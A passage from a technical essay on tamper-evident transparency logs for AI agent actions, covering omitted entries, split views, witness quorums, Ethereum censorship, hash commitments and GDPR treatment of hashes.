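The partial hash in step 3 is supposed to hide the website among others whose hashes begin the same way. Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, pointed out that this protection is weaker than it appears because some websites are far more popular than others. In one study, over 95% of page loads went to the top million domains. Once Google discounts the obscure candidates, the user's site may be one of only two likely ones. Chrome's engineers agreed that they had overlooked this. One of them still considered the loss of privacy small, because the checks are rare and carry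 no login details, though they do reveal the user's IP address.

This problem is hard to remove entirely because privacy conflicts with the need for evidence. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a proposal in which the browser would prove that some certificate was missing from a log without revealing which one. The auditor would know that the log had misbehaved but would have nothing to investigate, and could not tell whether ten reports concerned ten certificates or one. The researchers conclude that an auditor needs the actual certificate. The equivalent for an agent log would be showing an auditor the receipt for a particular person's instruction.

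### What sampling can and cannot find

Sampling is very good at detecting careless operators. Suppose 0.1% of the entries for which a log has issued receipts are missing, and an auditor checks 3,000 receipts at random. Each receipt has a 99.9% chance of being fine, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, or about 95%.

The number of receipts an auditor must check depends on the share of entries missing, and hardly at all on the size of the log. As a rule of thumb, the number needed to be 95% sure of finding a missing entry is about three divided by that share. If one entry in a million is missing, the auditor must check about three million receipts.

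The same sample is almost useless against an operator that wants to hide a single entry. In a log with a billion entries, 3,000 random checks have a three-in-a-million chance of including the receipt for that entry. Chrome's sampling has the same weakness, and in the exchange with Lehmkuhl, a Chrome engineer said that it "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack". If an attacker shows a victim a fake website with an unlogged certificate, the chance that Chrome selects that connection is about one in 10,000. The attacker could use the certificate on some 30,000 connections before the chance that Chrome had selected one of them reached 95%. Chrome's sampling has still caught real failures, including one at a log called Sabre in 2024.

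Missing entries might be easier to detect in an agent log, because a dispute shows which entries to check. Instead of sampling entries at random, the shopper's bank can ask for the receipt for the disputed instruction, check it against the log, and find out if the operator never added the entry. This depends on someone other than the provider holding the receipt. A website sends its receipts to every visitor, but an agent's provider doesn't have to give the shopper one. If providers had to do so at the time of the instruction, her copy would be evidence against both the provider and the log's operator.

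### Deliberate omission on Ethereum

Ayer's list contains no deliberate omissions. The best-documented case is Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many independent parties extend in turn. Every 12 seconds, the network chooses one participant at random to propose the next block of transactions. Most proposers rely on specialised builders to assemble the blocks and relays to pass them on. The proposer usually takes the block that pays best, without seeing what is in it. A builder can leave a transaction out, a relay can reject any block that contains it, and a proposer can choose to deal only with relays that reject such blocks.

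In August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't connect the payer with the recipient. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Some Ethereum relays began to reject blocks containing transactions with sanctioned addresses. *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* (Boss and Bodó, 2025) notes that the law did not clearly require everyone who filtered transactions to do so.

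By mid-October, more than half of new blocks already appeared to exclude sanctioned addresses, as Haig reported in *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*. The share reached roughly 80% in November but later dropped to 27% as proposers switched to relays that did not filter, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. In late August 2026, the tracking site MEV Watch attributed about 39% of relay deliveries to relays it classes as filtering. The site now counts deliveries, and several relays can deliver the same block, so this figure does not necessarily mean filtering has increased since the low point.

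These figures measure how many blocks passed through a filter, not how many transactions failed to get in. Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, examined every block from September 2022 to March 2023. They found that sanctioned transactions were twice as likely to appear in blocks made without the builder and relay system, and that relays that promised to filter let some through. Boss and Bodó likewise found that partial filtering did not keep sanctioned transactions off the network. This is partly because a transaction can wait for a block that accepts it. If 80% of blocks exclude it, the wait averages five blocks, or one minute.

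If an agent log had a single operator and that operator excluded an entry, there would be no other operator to include it 12 seconds later. Ethereum's experience is therefore better evidence of how readily operators will omit entries under pressure than of how little harm it does. The harm on Ethereum also went beyond delays. A court overturned the US sanctions on Tornado Cash in November 2024 and the Treasury lifted them in March 2025, but *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), which follows Tornado Cash until June 2025, found that activity had not recovered.

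Some transactions still got through, but this seems to have depended partly on the values of two large companies. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), by Jon Durfee and Michael Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines the ten largest proposers. Some never approved a block containing Tornado Cash transactions, while others approved hundreds a month. The two largest, with about 40% of blocks between them, kept approving such blocks even though those blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees. Durfee and Lee infer that these companies valued openness for its own sake. Financial incentives, which the designers had counted on to keep the system open, did not appear to help. If the two companies had changed their minds, the delays would have grown considerably.

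### Rules that force inclusion

Researchers could measure these omissions because Ethereum transactions circulate among thousands of computers, in a pool that anyone can watch, before they enter a block. In *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026) rank the waiting transactions by the tip each offers and work out which would have fitted into the block. They count a transaction as censored from that block if it would have fitted but did not appear, and if it was circulating at least three seconds before the block's turn began. In September 2025, they found an average of 8.3 such transactions per block.

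Most of those exclusions may have nothing to do with sanctions, since a builder can earn more by putting a private customer's transaction first. The *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, which promotes a new inclusion rule for Ethereum, acknowledges that dominant builders and relays now censor very few transactions. It argues that this could change suddenly and that the network should have a rule in place before then.

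Their rule is called FOCIL. For each block, the network selects a committee of validators (the participants who vote on blocks), and each member publishes a list of transactions waiting in the pool. In *EIP-7805*, Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues describe how the other validators store these lists and check the next block against them. These validators don't vote for a block that omits a listed transaction without a valid reason, such as a lack of space. One honest committee member is enough to get a transaction listed. The first dedicated test network was due to launch on 31 August 2026 with committees of 16, according to *focil-devnet-0 spec*. Ethereum.org's page on the upgrade, *Hegotá*, lists its main network launch as expected in the second quarter of 2027, with no confirmed date.

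A proposer can evade FOCIL by giving up its turn or filling the block with junk, though both cost money. Spiesberger and Hartenstein's main objection is that committee members face no penalty for leaving a transaction off their lists. They calculate that bribing an entire committee would cost less than €2 per block, while keeping a typical transaction out of a block today costs about €0.10. At 300 blocks an hour, censorship would cost at most €600 an hour instead of about €30, which a company or government could still afford.

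FairFIL, an alternative to existing proposals for limiting censorship on Ethereum, makes each builder publish a list of the transactions it left out. A committee checks that the list is complete, and the next builder must include everything on it or lose its entire reward for the block. A builder can therefore delay a transaction by one block but not indefinitely. FairFIL's designers estimate that longer censorship would cost about ten times as much as under existing proposals. Their estimate assumes that all validators see the same pool of pending transactions, which their measurements suggest is nearly true, and that bribes are paid only through Ethereum itself.

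The operator of an agent log should have to account for the entries it leaves out. In Hood's AGTP-LOG, by contrast, the operator notes rejected entries only in private records. A log could instead have submitters send a hash of each entry to several witnesses when they send the entry to the operator, and require the operator to include the entry or publish a reason for refusing. Witnesses could then detect when the operator refused an entry or broke a promise to include it, without seeing what the entry contained. They could not detect an instruction that the provider never sent to the operator or the witnesses.

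## How can an operator show different histories to different people?

With a split view, an operator can hide an entry from some readers while showing it to those who would notice if it were missing. Suppose a shopper holds a receipt for an instruction she gave her agent. If the instruction never appears in the log, she can use the receipt to prove that the operator broke its promise. But she has no grounds to complain if the operator shows her bank a log that includes the instruction, even if it shows a log without it to a regulator looking for agents that ignore their users.

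### Two valid logs under one name

In the earlier eight-entry log, the shopper's instruction is entry 6. The operator builds a second tree with the same first five entries, leaves out the instruction, moves entries 7 and 8 up one place, and adds a harmless entry at the end so that this tree also has eight entries. The operator then signs a checkpoint for each tree.

The bank gets the first checkpoint and a valid inclusion proof. The regulator downloads all eight entries of the second tree, computes the root and finds that it matches the signed root. If either of them kept a checkpoint from when the log had five entries, the operator can supply a valid consistency proof, because the first five entries are the same in both trees. Later proofs will also succeed, as long as the operator keeps extending both trees and never sends a reader a checkpoint from the other tree.

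The two checkpoints together prove that the operator showed different histories, because both give the log's size as eight and carry the operator's signature, but their roots differ. Anyone can check this without seeing the entries. If the bank's checkpoint covers six entries and the regulator's covers eight, different roots are normal, so the regulator uses its own copy of the log to compute the root at six entries and shows that the operator signed a different one for the bank. Anyone else can confirm the result with a consistency proof of a few hashes. Neither the bank nor the regulator could have forged the operator's signatures. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, a 2017 paper on logs for software updates, notes that the signatures show that the log is at fault.

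Evidence of this kind ended all four logs in Ayer's list that signed inconsistent checkpoints. Bringing the two checkpoints together is the hard part, because the bank and the regulator have no reason to contact each other about a log that has passed all their checks.

A split view is also awkward to maintain. The operator can never merge the two trees, and it has to recognise each reader on every visit, because sending one checkpoint to the wrong person could expose the split. This makes anonymous readers harder to deceive. But the operator of an agent log would probably know many of its readers, since banks and regulators tend to use registered accounts or familiar network addresses.

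### Why gossip saw little use

Readers could detect a split view by passing checkpoints to one another until someone receives two that conflict. Researchers call this gossip and have proposed many versions of it for certificate logs. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) proposes that people's devices exchange log data with the websites they visit. Even a country-wide firewall would probably not contain the evidence of a split view, because a single user could take it abroad and connect to a participating website. An attack on one person is harder to expose, because other participants might receive an alert but no tangible evidence against the log. Each would then have to try to confirm the alert independently.

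*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) reports that gossip protocols had seen "next to no deployment in the wild". It attributes this to designs that needed major changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many participants, or a blockchain. Privacy was another obstacle when readers also had to report missing certificates, as it was for Chrome's checks of receipts.

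*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed having routers and similar equipment collect the checkpoints that pass through them, so that readers wouldn't have to. Everyone behind a participating router would benefit without installing anything. However, the routers could read only unencrypted checkpoints, and they would detect a split view only after it had happened.

Kong, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *CTng* that CT still has no mechanism for checking that a log shows everyone the same history. Browsers instead require receipts from more than one log, usually two, so that an attacker would need both operators to cooperate. But the certificate authority chooses the logs, and it may be the attacker. An agent's provider would have the same advantage if it could choose two logs whose operators would cooperate with it.

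### How a witness blocks the second history

Readers don't need to find each other if the log has witnesses, which are several outside parties that the operator asks to sign each checkpoint before publishing it. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough of these signatures. This can prevent a split view, which gossip can reveal only after it has happened.

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the specification that current witness networks use, sets out the exchange roughly as follows:

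1. The log sends the witness its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the old size with its own record. If the sizes differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record.
3. It checks the proof. If the log has not grown, it checks that the root is also unchanged.
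4. It saves the new checkpoint, then returns its signature with the time.

The witness has to compare a new checkpoint with the last one it saved and save the new one in a single step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave the older checkpoint on record, and the witness might later sign a conflicting history.

In the example, a witness that has signed the bank's eight-entry checkpoint will refuse to sign the regulator's, because the two have the same size but different roots. The witness stores one checkpoint per log and doesn't need the entries or a copy of the tree, so it takes very few resources to run.

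The process is also fast enough for agents. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda (2025) reports that collecting witness signatures added less than a second to each update of a small public directory of encryption keys. In simulations by Meiklejohn and colleagues, checkpoints reached enough witnesses in under half a second in two of three settings. In the third, where a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and each witness was online 90% of the time, this took about three seconds.

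One witness's signature is weak evidence, though. It means only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, as a contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that runs logs of signed checksums, explained. A witness's first signature for a log means even less, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one. An operator could take the bank's checkpoint to one honest witness and the regulator's to another, and both would sign.

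### How many signatures are enough

To stop this, the groups of witnesses that sign for different readers must overlap. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, relying parties require *a* signatures, and monitors require *b*. In the shirt case, the bank is a relying party and the regulator acts as a monitor. The two checkpoints need *a + b* signatures between them. Each witness can supply at most one signature per checkpoint, so the number of witnesses that signed both is at least

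*a + b − n*.

An honest witness never signs conflicting checkpoints, so a single honest witness in the overlap makes the split view impossible. If *f* witnesses are dishonest, they could make up the whole overlap unless it is larger than *f*. The rule is therefore

*a + b − n > f*.

Valsorda mentions a policy under which readers would accept signatures from 3 out of 10 witness operators. In a Hacker News discussion, the user agwa objected that monitors would then need at least 8 of the 10. The formula gives the same answer, because 3 + *b* − 10 must be greater than 0 even if every witness is honest. If monitors required only 7, the operator could show the bank a checkpoint signed by three witnesses and the regulator a different one signed by the other seven. If two witnesses might be dishonest, monitors would need all ten signatures, and they couldn't accept a new checkpoint while any witness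 was offline.

If everyone uses the same quorum, *q*, the rule simplifies to 2*q* − *n* > *f*. With 10 witnesses, 2 of them dishonest, 2*q* must be more than 12, so the smallest quorum is 7. The log can then keep running with 3 witnesses missing. But if both dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, only one honest witness can be offline without stalling the log.

| Witnesses | Dishonest | Common quorum | Missing signatures it tolerates | Honest witnesses that can be offline if the dishonest ones refuse to sign |
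|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | None; the log stalls anyway |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

If every witness had to sign, one honest witness would be enough to prevent a split view, as Meiklejohn and colleagues note, but any witness could then halt the log by going offline.

Valsorda's own directory falls short of this standard. Its default policy requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys. The log could show different histories to different readers with the help of one dishonest witness, though Valsorda writes that it would take a quorum. Two pairs of witnesses may have only one member in common, so Geomys's witness could sign one history alongside Google's and another alongside Mullvad's while Google and Mullvad behaved honestly.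 Geomys also operates the directory, so the policy does not protect readers from Geomys itself. Requiring all three signatures would fix this, as would replacing Geomys's witness with one run by an honest outsider.

The Agent Record has a bigger gap because its top verdict, "witnessed", requires only one independent witness's signature. If *a* is 1, monitors must collect signatures from every witness, even when all the witnesses are honest. If one witness is dishonest, no number of signatures is enough.

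Fewer signatures can be enough if the checkers compare checkpoints before signing. In CTng, the design by Kong and colleagues, each monitor forwards the checkpoint it received to the others, waits, and signs only if no conflicting one turns up. To withstand two dishonest members, CTng needs five monitors and three signatures. Witnesses that don't communicate would need seven members and five signatures to prevent a split view and keep the log running if the two dishonest members refused to sign. But CTng's monitors must download all the entries, keep their clocks roughly aligned and reach one another within a known time. The prototype ran with 32 monitors and tolerated 8 faulty ones, but it is not in use on the web.

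### Old checkpoints can hide new entries

Witnesses alone do not stop an operator from serving an old checkpoint. Suppose the bank accepts the eight-entry checkpoint at noon, and ten minutes later the operator gives the regulator the five-entry one, which a full quorum signed that morning. Sigsum (2021) discusses how an attacker could use this to slow down a monitor if the attacker controls everyone the monitor talks to but cannot get the witnesses to sign a forked log. In the Hacker News discussion, agwa also pointed out that Valsorda's monitoring software did not check whether a checkpoint was recent.

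The timestamp on a witness's signature is meant to solve this. Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness that signs a checkpoint with a timestamp states that it is the largest consistent version of the log the witness has seen as of that time. An honest witness that signed the eight-entry checkpoint before noon will therefore not sign the five-entry one afterwards. If the regulator accepts only signatures dated after noon, and the quorums overlap as above, at least one honest witness in its quorum also signed for the bank, so the regulator's checkpoint must cover all eight entries. The same quorum would not guarantee this without the time requirement.

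A log has to renew its signatures even when it has no new entries, or monitors can't tell whether nothing has happened or they are seeing an old checkpoint. Valsorda's directory renews once a day if nothing changes. If monitors therefore accepted checkpoints up to a day old, the operator could hide a new entry from them for about a day. Witnesses seem to have enough capacity for a shorter interval. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page reports that the company, a volunteer witness operator, load-tested one of its witnesses at 600 requests per second and 50,000 logs, or one request per log about every 83 seconds.

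Monitors also have to act on missing signatures. Developers in a Sigsum discussion proposed that a monitor record when each witness last signed and when the log last reached its quorum, then raise an alert if too many recent signatures were missing. The alert could not establish whether the log was hiding something or the witnesses had gone offline. The witness protocol also does not yet fully specify how monitors would get more signatures than ordinary readers do. Until it does, requiring the same quorum for relying parties and monitors is probably safer than setting a lower one for relying parties.

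### Who runs the witnesses

The first sizeable witness network used OmniWitness, software from Google's TrustFabric team that watched several existing logs, including those for Go packages and Android software. According to transparency.dev, participants had trouble keeping the software and its list of logs up to date. TrustFabric then built the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software, and 15 custodians around the world each installed one.

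Those 15 devices should count as one witness in the quorum rule. The custodians hold them, but transparency.dev acknowledges that TrustFabric operates the network and is the only "reputational unit" behind it. If a policy required 10 of the 15 signatures, Google, or anyone able to compel it, could provide them without any other organisation. Extra machines do help an honest organisation stay online, and Valsorda describes policies that accept a signature from any of an organisation's machines. Those machines must share a record of what they have signed. Otherwise, a log operator could show two of them different histories, and the honest organisation would endorse both.

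The Witness Network, at witness-network.org, is the current attempt to bring in more organisations. It publishes lists of logs that participating witnesses load automatically, so a new log's operator doesn't have to negotiate with each witness. Valsorda submitted a few lines of configuration and soon had "a handful of witnesses". The people who maintain the lists have some power, because witnesses reject logs they don't recognise. The lists are in transparency.dev's code repository, so Google's team is closely involved too.

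Witness services are still new. Google offers development and staging witnesses and is preparing one for production. It warns that nobody should rely on the development witnesses "for any reason", but Valsorda's policy includes one of them. IPng Networks runs a testing witness and a staging witness on a best-effort basis and promises to support them until December 2029. It has no launch date for its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says that the witness's uptime monitoring doesn't page anyone, and that the witness shares a machine with the company's production certificate logs. IPng and Google both use OmniWitness, so a bug in that software could affect both companies' witnesses.

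An outage at a staging witness might have little effect on a single purchase dispute. But if a log refused to issue receipts without a quorum of witnesses, losing that quorum would force agents waiting for receipts to stop. The web may eventually provide better evidence of how reliable witnesses can be. The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) would build signatures from outside checkers into certificates, so websites would depend on those checkers every day.

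### What a fully witnessed log can still get wrong

Witnesses do not read the entries, so those built for software logs can easily be reused for agent logs. For the same reason, ten honest witnesses would sign the checkpoint even if the shopper's provider had logged a false instruction or none at all. Auditors of key directories, such as those Signal uses, also check that each update follows the directory's rules, but they can't establish what a person told an agent either.

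A witness's signature does not guarantee that anyone can read the log. The operator could obtain signatures for a checkpoint and then refuse to serve the entries it covers. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* lets a witness also state, for example, that it has copied the log up to that point. Such a witness would also be a mirror, so it would need much more storage and would have access to the contents of the entries.

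One proposal keeps the entries private. Under an individual draft posted with the IETF (2026) in August, the company that produces the records would keep the full log and publish only witnessed checkpoints. Each checkpoint stays small however many entries it covers, so this could suit agents that take thousands of actions an hour. The company could not rewrite or reorder the records without leaving evidence, but a regulator would have to ask the company for access to them.

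## What can an operator learn from the log, and does recording only hashes prevent it?

If a log publishes its entries as well as its checkpoints, outsiders can examine the evidence directly. But an agent's records describe people's lives and companies' dealings in great detail, so many designs log hashes instead. Hashing hides the contents well if submitters first combine each record with a secret random value, but otherwise it often hides very little.

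### What a complete log would reveal

If a log held the full text of every instruction and action, readers could see what people bought and what they looked at but decided against. Two entries showing that a woman's agent looked up fertility clinics and then cleared a week of meetings would reveal more about her than a month of card transactions. The log would also reveal negotiating positions, so a retailer that could read a shopper's $30 limit would have a good reason to charge $29.99. Even the number of entries would be informative, because a competitor could use it to count a platform's daily orders. The competitor could also see which suppliers the platform uses and notice when a large customer leaves.

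The operator sees all of this, plus some things that never appear in the log, such as the network address behind each submission, the exact time it arrived, and the submissions it turned away. It can hardly avoid collecting some of this, because it has to stop people from flooding the log. Sigsum (2022) compared how two software logs did so. Sigstore limited submissions by network address, while Sigsum accepted requests only from keys listed under a domain name, so it could set a limit for each domain. Either way, the operator learns something about who is submitting. If an agent's provider submits entries for all its users, the operator sees the provider's address and not the shopper's, but it still learns how much business the provider does.

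The operator can also see who requests which entries. A developer that ran its own log could therefore notice a regulator requesting everything about its agents, and learn about an investigation before the regulator announced it.

### Email addresses in Sigstore's log

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, put its users' email addresses in a public log. By default, developers logged in through an account with another company, such as GitHub. Sigstore then issued a short-lived certificate containing that account's email address and published the certificate in the log. In a post from around 2022, Sigstore showed a search for one address that returned 112 entries. It warned that a developer's GitHub address would appear even if the developer had kept it private on GitHub.

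The addresses are useful because developers can search for their own and find out if someone else has signed software in their name. Sigstore suggested a partial fix, in which an intermediary would replace each address with a hash of the address combined with a secret value. The same developer would always get the same hash, so users could tell that two releases came from the same person without knowing who it was. But anyone who linked one release to a developer could then link all of that developer's releases.

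Sigstore also considered redaction, where the log stops serving an entry but keeps its hash. The tree needs only the hash, so every proof still works. Monitors would check that the person concerned had asked for the removal, and a waiting period would make it harder for attackers to use redaction to hide what they had done.

Redacting a log does not change existing copies of it, though. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) introduced an easily searchable public copy of Sigstore's signature log, so that researchers would no longer have to download every entry themselves. Anyone else can also copy the log without announcing it.

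### How to guess what a hash stands for

Redaction also leaves a hash behind, and for many agent records the hash is enough to recover the contents. An attacker can't calculate a record directly from its hash, but if there are few possible records, they can hash them all and see which one matches.

A payment to one of 1,000 merchants, for any amount to the cent up to $1,000, has 10⁸ possible records, because there are 100,000 possible amounts for each merchant. At an assumed 10⁹ hashes a second, which a good graphics card can exceed, an attacker could hash them all in a tenth of a second. The attacker would need to do this only once, because a table of all 10⁸ hashes would identify every such payment in the log. The table would take up 3.2 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

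Adding the time of the payment gives limited protection, because an attacker can tell from the log roughly when each entry arrived. If checkpoints appear every five minutes, the attacker has only 300,000 millisecond timestamps to try.

| What the record contains | Possible records | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant and amount | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| A ten-digit phone number | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
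| Merchant, amount and time to the millisecond, within a known five minutes | 3 × 10¹³ | About 8 hours |
| Merchant, amount and a secret random value of 128 bits | 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ | About 10³⁰ years |

The secret random value in the last row turns the hash into a commitment. If *m* is the record and *r* is the random value, the submitter logs

*C* = hash(*r* followed by *m*).

To open the commitment later, someone gives *r* and *m* to the shopper's bank. The bank hashes them, checks that the result equals *C*, and uses an inclusion proof to check that *C* is in the log. The submitter can't swap in a different instruction, because the hash would no longer match *C*.

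Each record needs its own random value. If a provider used the same value for every record, opening one in a dispute would reveal that value, and anyone who saw it could go back to guessing the contents of the others.

The Agent Record, the draft on the IETF website, has agents log plain SHA-256 hashes of their stored memory and does not specify adding a secret value before hashing. An operator could therefore guess a short memory, such as a one-line note that a user has diabetes, and check the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the log. A long memory file would be hard to guess.

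### Who keeps the secret value

A commitment is useless as evidence without *r*, because nobody can open the entry. The agent's provider can most easily keep *r*, since it creates the record. But if the record would count against the provider, the provider could claim to have lost *r*.

The shopper should therefore get the record and the random value with her receipt. Her phone could store them automatically. But people lose phones, and Figuera acknowledges a similar weakness in Sello, where an owner who loses the decryption key can never read past receipts again. A backup with a third party would solve this, but the third party could then read everything. A compromise is to split the value into three shares, held by the shopper, the provider and her bank, any two of which can rebuild it. The provider then couldn't block the opening alone, and it couldn't be blamed if only the shopper had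 lost her share.

The log operator should not hold any of these values. If it did, it would be back to reading the log.

### What commitments still leak

A commitment hides what a record contains, but the log still shows when the record arrived and which other entries carry the same identifier. Suppose each entry shows a permanent code for the shopper's account, a million accounts use the log, and each checkpoint adds entries from 1,000 of them at random. A retailer that knows when she bought a shirt can narrow her code down to 1,000 candidates. After a second purchase, only about one other code will have appeared in both checkpoints by chance, because each of the other candidates has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing again. After a third, the chance that any other code still fits is about one in 1,000. The retailer can then tell whenever her agent acts, but not what it does.

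Giving each entry a new identifier prevents this. The shopper's software could derive the identifiers from a secret key, so that she could find her own entries while they looked unrelated to everyone else. But monitors could no longer count how many entries one agent had made or notice a sudden burst of activity from it.

Batching hides timing and volume from the operator. A provider could collect 10,000 commitments, build its own Merkle tree from them and log only the root once an hour. Each record's proof would then need up to 14 extra hashes, which adds little data. The delay matters more, because until the provider submits the root, it can still rewrite the shopper's instruction, and her agent can't get a receipt from the log before it places the order. Shorter batches reduce both problems but reveal more about timing.

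Encrypting the entries hides their contents and lets the owner read them from the log without keeping a separate copy, but the information that stays readable can be sensitive. Each of Figuera's encrypted receipts has a readable header that identifies the service that signed it, so a receipt from a clinic reveals that someone's agent contacted the clinic. The header also contains a hash of the agent's authorisation token, so anyone who has the token can compute the hash and find the agent's other receipts. Because the agent shows its token to every service it calls, a retailer could see which rival shops the agent had visited and when, unless the agent used a different token for each service. Figuera requires at least 128 unpredictable bits in each token, which stops strangers from guessing it but doesn't stop services that already have the token from finding the agent's receipts.

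Messaging services have dealt with a related problem in their key directories. If a directory filed each key under a plain hash of the user's phone number, anyone could find out who uses the service in about ten seconds at the rate above. Several directories instead use a verifiable random function, a kind of keyed hash. The operator uses a secret key to turn each phone number into a random-looking position in the directory, and can prove it did so correctly without revealing the key. Outsiders can test a guess only by asking the operator, which can limit the number of queries. An agent log could use the same method to file entries by account. This would protect shoppers from other readers, but not from the operator, which has the key and could test as many guesses as it liked.

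### Looking up an entry in private

The simplest way to keep lookups private is to avoid them. If the shopper's phone stores the inclusion proof and a witnessed checkpoint with her receipt, it can send them to the bank, which then doesn't need to contact the operator. This works for any log that returns a proof when an entry is added, but it doesn't help a bank that wants to check the log for entries the shopper didn't keep.

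For those cases, cryptographers have developed private information retrieval, which lets a reader fetch an entry without revealing which one. The basic version needs two servers with identical copies of the log, such as the operator's server and a mirror. Suppose the bank wants entry 6 from a log of eight entries. It picks a random set, for example entries 1, 4 and 7, and asks the first server to combine them with the XOR operation, which cancels out anything that appears twice. It asks the second server to do the same with entries 1, 4, 6 and 7. When the bank XORs the two answers, entries 1, 4 and 7 cancel out, leaving entry 6. Each server receives a random set of entries, so neither can tell which one the bank wanted unless they share the requests they received.

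The problem is that each server has to read half the log, on average, for every request. For a billion receipts of 467 bytes, the size of Figuera's, that comes to about 230 gigabytes per lookup. Newer methods take much less work, but Figuera still expects private retrieval to add significant overhead and leaves it for a later version of Sello. Private retrieval also doesn't hide that the bank is looking something up.

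### What monitors lose

Certificate logs exposed misconduct at WoSign and Symantec because people could read the certificates. A monitor that sees only commitments can check that the log is growing properly and that receipts match entries, but it cannot see that thousands of agents on one platform are ignoring their users' spending limits. Adding readable labels, such as the type of action or a price band, lets monitors see more, but it also reveals more to everyone else, and each label gives an attacker more to match against outside information.

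Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this problem. They let a provider prove that a hidden record satisfies a rule without revealing the record. For example, a provider could prove that each purchase cost less than the user's limit while keeping both figures secret. But someone has to choose the rule in advance, and the shirt purchase would have passed this one because its price wasn't the problem.

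A false record still produces a valid commitment. The Agent Record says that its hashes show only that the content has not changed since the agent logged it, and forbids software from presenting them as proof that the content is true. Hiding the contents also makes it easier for the provider to log contradictory records. It could log two commitments at noon, one to an instruction to buy the shirt and one to an instruction not to buy it, and later open whichever suited it. Both would have valid proofs and the correct timestamp. In a readable log, a monitor might notice the contradiction. With commitments, the best defence is probably for the shopper's own device to confirm the instruction and keep the receipt, so that she can show which commitment the provider gave her.

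### Opening one record without opening the rest

Commitments let someone show a record to one person at a time. The shopper can open her instruction for her bank, and if each record has its own random value, the bank learns nothing about her other purchases. A submitter can also commit separately to each part of a record, such as the merchant, the price and the instruction, and join the commitments in a small tree. The shopper can then open the instruction and keep the merchant hidden. Each part needs its own random value, or the bank could find a hidden price by trying all 100,000 possibilities.

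Courts and auditors have a harder job because they often want every record on a subject. If a court orders a provider to open all of a shopper's instructions from March, the provider could open ten and leave out an eleventh, and the court couldn't find it if identifiers kept changing. Consecutive numbers inside the committed records would again expose gaps, but they wouldn't reveal a missing record at the end of the series unless the shopper or someone else knew the last number.

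Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well as to the owner, so that the regulator could read it during an audit without the owner's help. This would stop an owner from withholding records, but it would also let the regulator read far more than one disputed entry. A single key would decrypt every receipt addressed to that regulator, and nobody could tell from the log how many it had read.

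### Whether a hash counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Append-only logs are built to make deletions visible, so they are bound to conflict with this right. The closest official guidance is about blockchains and comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) became final in July 2026, with very few changes from the April 2025 draft, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. The guidelines carry over fairly well to agent logs that are not blockchains, because the GDPR covers personal data in any kind of log and much of the advice concerns records that are hard to delete.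 However, parts of the guidelines exclude ledgers that one organisation controls for its own use.

The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in readable, encrypted or hashed form, and says that plain hashes generally do not provide enough confidentiality on a public one. Hashes made with a secret key or random value are better, but they still count as personal data, as does encrypted data. The EDPB also warns that if a blockchain lasts indefinitely, even the best encryption on it will eventually become breakable. This is a concern for public logs of encrypted receipts, because anyone can copy the receipts now and decrypt them once the encryption can be broken.

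The EDPB is more favourable towards commitments, but it has in mind only "perfectly hiding" schemes, where every possible record could have produced the same commitment, so no amount of computing power would reveal the right one. Once the original data and the secret value are gone, it considers such a commitment useless for recovering or recognising the data. The hash commitments described above are closer to what the EDPB calls salted hashes. With perfectly hiding schemes, someone with enough computing power could pass off a different record as the one originally committed to. The most common of these schemes prevent this by relying on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so they would protect privacy for longer than they would preserve the evidence.

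Whether a hash is personal data may also depend on who has it. In the leading case, the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks in the EU, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments and passed some of the comments to Deloitte with codes in place of names. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that such data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people concerned. It also held that an organisation's duty to tell people where it will send their data depends on whether that organisation can identify them. An agent's provider would therefore have to tell the shopper that it was sending commitments about her to a log operator, even if the operator could not identify her.

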